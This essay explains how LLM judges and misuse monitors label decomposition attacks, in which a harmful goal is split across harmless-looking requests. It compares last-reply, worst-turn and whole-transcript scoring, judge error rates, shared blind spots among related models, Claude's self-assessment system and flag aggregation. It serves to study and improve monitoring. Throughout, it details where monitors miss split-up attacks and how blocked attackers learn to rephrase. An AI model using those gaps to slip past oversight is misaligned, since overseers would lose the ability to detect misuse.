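An annotator who needs six minutes per conversation can label about 80 in a working day. Benchmarks can contain thousands of conversations, and a provider's traffic can contain many millions, so researchers and providers often use an LLM judge, a language model that assigns labels or scores. They still have to choose what the judge scores, and some common choices make decomposition attacks impossible to recognise.

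### The last reply, the worst turn or the whole transcript

A judge can score the model's last reply, score every turn and keep the highest score, or give the whole transcript one score. Suppose a judge in the office knows that nobody may find out about the party. It assumes a reader who is 25% sure that there is a party, and estimates how sure each text it scores would make that reader. It labels the conversation harmful if the estimate reaches 90%.

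| Conversation | Last reply | Worst turn | Whole transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks whether there is a party, hears "yes" and then asks about the printer | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| The user asks about the food and then about the directors | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the first conversation the user gets the forbidden answer and then changes the subject, so a judge that scores only the last reply misses it. In the second, neither answer is conclusive alone, so only a judge that combines them reaches 90%. Giving the judge the whole transcript doesn't guarantee that it will combine the answers. If its instructions ask whether the conversation contains a harmful message, it will probably look only for the worst turn.

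*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) turns existing attacks into a reusable safety test. In the multi-turn version, the tested model writes the next reply in a conversation whose earlier replies came from other models. A judge model decides whether the attack succeeded from the harmful goal and this last reply alone. The comparison is fair because every model continues the same conversations, and the researchers report that their judge agrees well with people. The method suits escalating attacks, where the last reply is supposed to contain the harm. In a decomposition attack, a model could supply the missing piece and still pass, because the judge doesn't see the earlier replies.

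Many ready-made judges have the same limit. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six that are common in jailbreak research, and all six take one harmful question and one response. But one, JADES, could probably be adapted. It splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions, scores how well the response answers each, and adds up the weighted scores. A total of 0.25 counts as at least a partial success. If a user spread five equally weighted sub-questions over five turns, each reply would score at most 0.2 and count as a failure, while the five replies together could score 1. A judge that pooled the replies before scoring them would catch this attack. It would need to know the user's goal, though, which researchers know in a test but providers usually don't know in real traffic.

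A single score can also mix what the user wanted with what the model did. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the request and the reply separately, and agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. It also counts refusing an honest request as a failure. When a request is split across messages, both scores would have to cover the whole conversation.

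### How reliable are the judges?

Judges make many mistakes even on single replies. Mu compared the six judges' verdicts with human labels on two sets of responses. JADES did best on both, agreeing with people on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives one overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the second set. A judge that always answered "failed" would have scored 78% there, because people had labelled only 73 of the 330 responses successful.

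The published precision and F1 score imply that the JailbreakBench judge marked about 85 responses as successful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. These errors partly cancel in the overall success rate, which comes out at 26% instead of 22%. They would be a bigger problem for a developer training a monitor on the same labels, because about a third of the "harmful" examples would be wrong.

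Five of the six judges ran on the same language model, so the differences between those five come from their instructions and procedures. The judge from JailbreakRadar can count a reply as successful if it gives any of the requested information or merely expresses willingness to help, while JailMeter requires a reasonably complete answer. The two could easily disagree about a reply that supplies one piece of a split-up task, even if each applied its own definition correctly.

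The choice of judge model can matter just as much. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 10,389 multi-turn attacks and had four judges decide how often they worked. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each judge counted as successful on the first try against three of the tested models.

| Judge | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 83.3 | 81.1 | 74.8 |
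| GPT-4o mini | 26.6 | 48.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 73.5 | 75.2 | 68.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 43.9 | 42.9 | 59.3 |

Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, the two newer judges, differ by about 30 percentage points on each of the first two models. The older two, GPT-4o mini and Llama Guard, differ by 57 points on DeepSeek, which GPT-4o mini rated by far the safest of the three models and Llama Guard rated the least safe.

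Song and colleagues also had people label a sample of the replies. The agreement figures imply that people judged about 90% of DeepSeek's replies harmful, and that Llama Guard flagged about 81% of these and the GPT judge about 4%. On replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, the GPT judge agreed with people more than Llama Guard did, with a kappa of 0.74 against 0.53. So a judge validated on one model's replies may not work on another's. The paper names the GPT judge as GPT-4o mini in the main experiment but GPT-4.1 mini in the human check, so these may be different models.

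Agreement also varies by topic. On DeepSeek's replies, Qwen3Guard's verdicts matched the GPT judge's 91% of the time for financial crime but only 22% for unlicensed legal advice. People probably also find harmful legal advice harder to define than financial crime.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four companies' models resist jailbreaks in five dangerous fields. GPT-5.4 mini scored each reply on how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how much it contained from a list of harmful content. A jailbreak attempt counted as successful only if all three scores were high enough. Members of the team also labelled 600 of the attempts, and the automated verdict matched theirs on 89.0% of them. It counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology.

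Requiring three high scores makes false alarms rare, but the judge often misses real successes. This affects the leaderboard because the researchers call a jailbreak "universal" if it works on more than 75% of the goals in a field. If the judge missed a third of every jailbreak's successes in biology, one that always worked would appear to work only 67% of the time and wouldn't count as universal. The researchers found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, so the judge must miss a smaller share of successes for the strongest attacks, though slightly weaker ones could still go uncounted.

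The judge made these errors even though it knew the goal behind each reply and the researchers had chosen goals with little or no legitimate use. Some of the cases counted as missed may be human mistakes, because the labellers were experts in testing models rather than in biology. Two of them independently labelled a fifth of the sample and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. Recognising a split-up goal from ordinary questions would be much harder, both for a judge and for the people checking it.

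### When related models write, label and monitor

A language model can write the attacks for a benchmark, label them and serve as the monitor under test. Sometimes closely related models fill all three roles, and their shared mistakes can make the results look better than they are.

This can happen when the same judge both selects the attacks and scores them. To build MultiBreak, Song and colleagues kept attacks that Llama Guard and GPT-4o mini labelled successful, and later used the same two judges to measure success. If 100 of 1,000 candidate attacks really work, a judge that recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly accepts 10% of failed ones will keep 90 good attacks and 90 bad ones. If it scores the same replies again, the measured success rate will be 100%, although the true rate is 50%. Song and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring success across several models and judges,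 and by adding the two newer judges, which had no part in choosing the attacks.

Shared blind spots are harder to remove. A model that doesn't connect the food and the directors with the party won't write that attack, will label the conversation harmless if someone else writes it, and won't flag the conversation when used as a monitor. The test then records no error at any stage. Using models from different companies helps to the extent that they make different mistakes, but many of them learn from similar text, and some learn from another model's labels.

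Tests on synthetic conversations can also miss false alarms on harmless users. Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear weapons queries on synthetic exchanges whose correct labels it knew. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms, which Anthropic took as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. This is weak evidence, because real conversations can cause false alarms that synthetic ones don't, as in *Conf-Guard*.

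Human review can expose shared mistakes if people also read cases on which the models agree. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes using the company's own models to grade Claude's replies before release, including in long conversations, with additional human review. Timm and colleagues had people relabel every attempt on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, without showing them the earlier labels. The relabelling corrected some human mistakes but couldn't find attempts that both had labelled wrongly, so the 89.0% may be slightly too high.

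### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Providers also use language models to label real traffic. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then reports:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, such as one that may break Anthropic's usage policy
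- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- in one sentence, what led to the assessment

The format keeps the request separate from the model's response, as Oathout and colleagues recommend. The label means "potentially harmful", whether or not the user meant harm.

The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the extra computation at under 2%, whereas a separate monitor that rereads everything can need nearly a quarter as much computation as the service itself. A provider can therefore have a capable model label every conversation, instead of using a small classifier or checking only a sample.

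More capable models are also much better at catching violations. 凤凰网 reports a test of models in four sizes, where the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%, both at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the researchers left all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many of them. This fits the argument of *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that detecting misuse is a capability that improves as general models improve. Catching kinds of misuse that were left out of training is encouraging for detecting decomposition attacks, since no training set can list every goal that a user might split up.

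O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the system relies on a model to report on itself. If a user has talked Claude into cooperating, the same manipulation may distort the assessment, while a separate monitor hasn't taken part in the conversation. This is a serious problem for jailbreaks, but it matters less for decomposition attacks, where the user doesn't need to talk the model into anything. In those cases, Claude may have answered because it didn't connect the requests, and it may fail to connect them again when it assesses the conversation. It does have an advantage the second time, because it is explicitly told to consider the conversation as a whole.

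Anthropic runs the assessment in the background and does not use it to block replies. According to 凤凰网, when the researchers tried it as a live filter, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker learns which message caused the problem and can try another. Users don't see the background labels, so they can't use them to test their wording.

### What 78% means

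On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier considers high-priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model with detailed instructions, and its verdicts serve as the ground truth. The 78% therefore measures agreement with another model, not the share of real misuse that Claude finds.

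An invented example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are real misuse, and the stronger classifier finds 800 of them with no false alarms.

| | Flagged by the stronger classifier | Not flagged by it |
|---|---|---|
| Real misuse | 800 | 200 |
| Harmless | 0 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by Claude | 624 | 9,992 |

Claude flags 78% of the 800 (624) and 1% of the other 999,200 (9,992). In the evaluation, all 9,992 count as false alarms, but they could include anywhere from none to all of the 200 cases that the stronger classifier missed. Claude's true recall is therefore between 62% (624 of 1,000) and 82% (824 of 1,000). Only 6% to 8% of its flags would be correct, because misuse is rare in this example. If some of the stronger classifier's flags were also false alarms, the range for recall would be wider.

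The true figure is likely to be nearer the lower end if the two models miss the same conversations. They may well do so, because Claude learned to make these assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and 凤凰网 notes that Claude inherits that model's blind spots. But Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified, which is some evidence against such an overlap.

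The 78% also doesn't measure how well Claude recognises decomposition attacks. Most misuse is easier to spot, and the stronger classifier is likely to miss split-up goals too. The 94% is probably even less informative about these attacks, because a conversation of ordinary-looking requests is unlikely to receive a high priority.

### From flags to reviewed accounts

Reviewers can't read 10,000 flagged conversations for every million, so Anthropic combines the flags. According to 凤凰网, the system groups them by organisation every night, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the company's safety team.

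Counting flags removes most random false alarms, but it doesn't treat all users alike. The table assumes that each account has 20 conversations in a day, that a reviewer sees the account after three flags, and that the flags are independent. The rates in the second column are invented.

| Account | Chance that each conversation is flagged | Chance that the account reaches a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
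| Ordinary user | 1% | 0.1% |
| Misuser who splits up the work carefully | 5% | 8% |
| Honest security specialist | 30% | 96% |

The specialist's conversations are far more likely to reach a reviewer than the careful misuser's. One remedy is to tell the monitor about authorised work. 凤凰网 describes an option to note in the assessment instruction that a customer is testing a particular system, so that Claude passes work on that system and still flags attacks on others. The note is only as reliable as the check on the customer, so this is another use for vetting professionals.

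Finding a careful misuser requires reading their conversations together, because adding up weak flags doesn't show how the requests are related. Brown and colleagues' monitors did this with simulated users, and some of the monitors improved considerably. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe another approach in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, which makes a long history short enough to judge. But the first summary has to keep the details that matter later. If a user asks about Friday's catering, nothing in the question shows that the day will be important, so the summary may leave it out.

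### What confirms or overturns a label

A human reviewer can use evidence that the model didn't have, such as who owns the account. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that when Anthropic discovered the filters had been off, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though the wider review identified a handful of possibly dual-use conversations.

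For about 95% of the flagged transcripts, the company explained the flag by finding out who had sent the messages and why. Sonnet 5 may still have described the content correctly. If a dataset kept Sonnet 5's labels as examples of misuse, most of the examples would show people doing their jobs. Marking them all harmless would train a monitor to ignore dangerous requests. It would be better to record both what the messages contain and why they were sent.

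Review can also confirm a flag. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment found more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. An innocent explanation is unlikely for that many violations. In September, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group using Claude to write automated scripts for romance and investment scams. In the five biology cases, however, Anthropic banned the accounts without establishing that the scientists intended harm.

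Reviewers who see Claude's verdict and one-sentence explanation first may also agree too readily, as annotators do when they receive a suggested label. A provider could measure this effect by hiding the assessment from some reviewers and comparing their verdicts with those of the others.

### Why missed misuse leaves no label

People normally review only what a monitor flags. A decomposition attack that no monitor flags looks the same in the records as an innocent conversation, so a monitor trained on those records will probably pass it too. The provider will see no sign of the problem, because it knows only about the cases it caught.

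Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would reveal some of the missed cases, but it would take a lot of reviewers' time. In the example of a million conversations, if Claude's recall is 62%, it misses 376 cases of misuse among about 989,000 unflagged conversations, or one in 2,600. Reviewers would have to read about 26,000 conversations to find ten cases. At six minutes each, that would take 2,600 hours, even assuming the reviewers could recognise a split-up attack.

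A second monitor offers a cheaper way to estimate how many cases are missed. Suppose one monitor finds 80 confirmed cases and another finds 60, of which 48 are the same. The second monitor found 60% of the first one's cases. If the two make unrelated mistakes, it presumably found 60% of all cases, so there are about 100 in total and both monitors missed about eight. But if both monitors tend to miss the same kinds of cases, the estimate leaves out many of the cases the provider most needs to know about.

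The remaining labels come from outside the provider. Police learned about the Las Vegas attacker's questions to ChatGPT only after the explosion. Victims, banks and other AI companies can also identify a misuser whom the provider overlooked, and the provider can then reread the account's history knowing what the user was trying to do. These labels are among the most valuable for studying decomposition attacks, because they don't depend on a monitor having flagged anything. But they are rare and tend to arrive late, and the provider can use them only if it still has the conversations.

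### Looking across requests without keeping the data

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want this. But Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the existing safeguards for these customers screen each request separately, so they can miss an attack spread over several. One operation in Anthropic's September threat report targeted roughly 50 organisations, using an AI agent that delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

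Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise that the company worked out with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud storage, and automated systems search them for patterns across requests. When the system finds a possible threat, it sends the customer's security team a "safety case" that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's team investigates the alert itself, as Abdullahi (2026) also describes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that a public beta began in November.

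The privacy objection to monitoring across requests is that it exposes everyone's confidential work to catch a few misusers. Anthropic replies that some threats, such as someone using a customer's stolen login, are hard to detect without monitoring traffic, and that its design doesn't require the company to hold the data. Customers encrypt the stored conversations with their own keys. According to Pogorelec, employees of Anthropic and of the cloud companies can't read them, and nobody uses them to train models or classifiers.

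This addresses the worry about who holds the data better than the worry about being watched, since a machine still reads every conversation. The same complaint applies to self-assessment, which 凤凰网 described in a headline as secret, round-the-clock surveillance of users. O'Shei raises a separate concern, that a customer relying on self-assessment has no independent check on the provider's verdicts. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes a similar problem for research. Its authors couldn't test the leading companies' monitoring systems because they had no access to them.

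Handing the investigation to the customer helps with labelling because the customer's security team can find out which employee sent the requests and what that person was working on. The team can therefore often determine the purpose of the requests when the provider can't. This works less well if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the alert then goes to the people it is about.

The promise that protects customers' privacy also limits what Anthropic can learn. When a customer's security team confirms that a series of harmless-looking requests was an attack, it has a real decomposition attack with a reliable label, which researchers in this field lack. But the conversation stays in the customer's storage, and Anthropic can't use it to train a better monitor.
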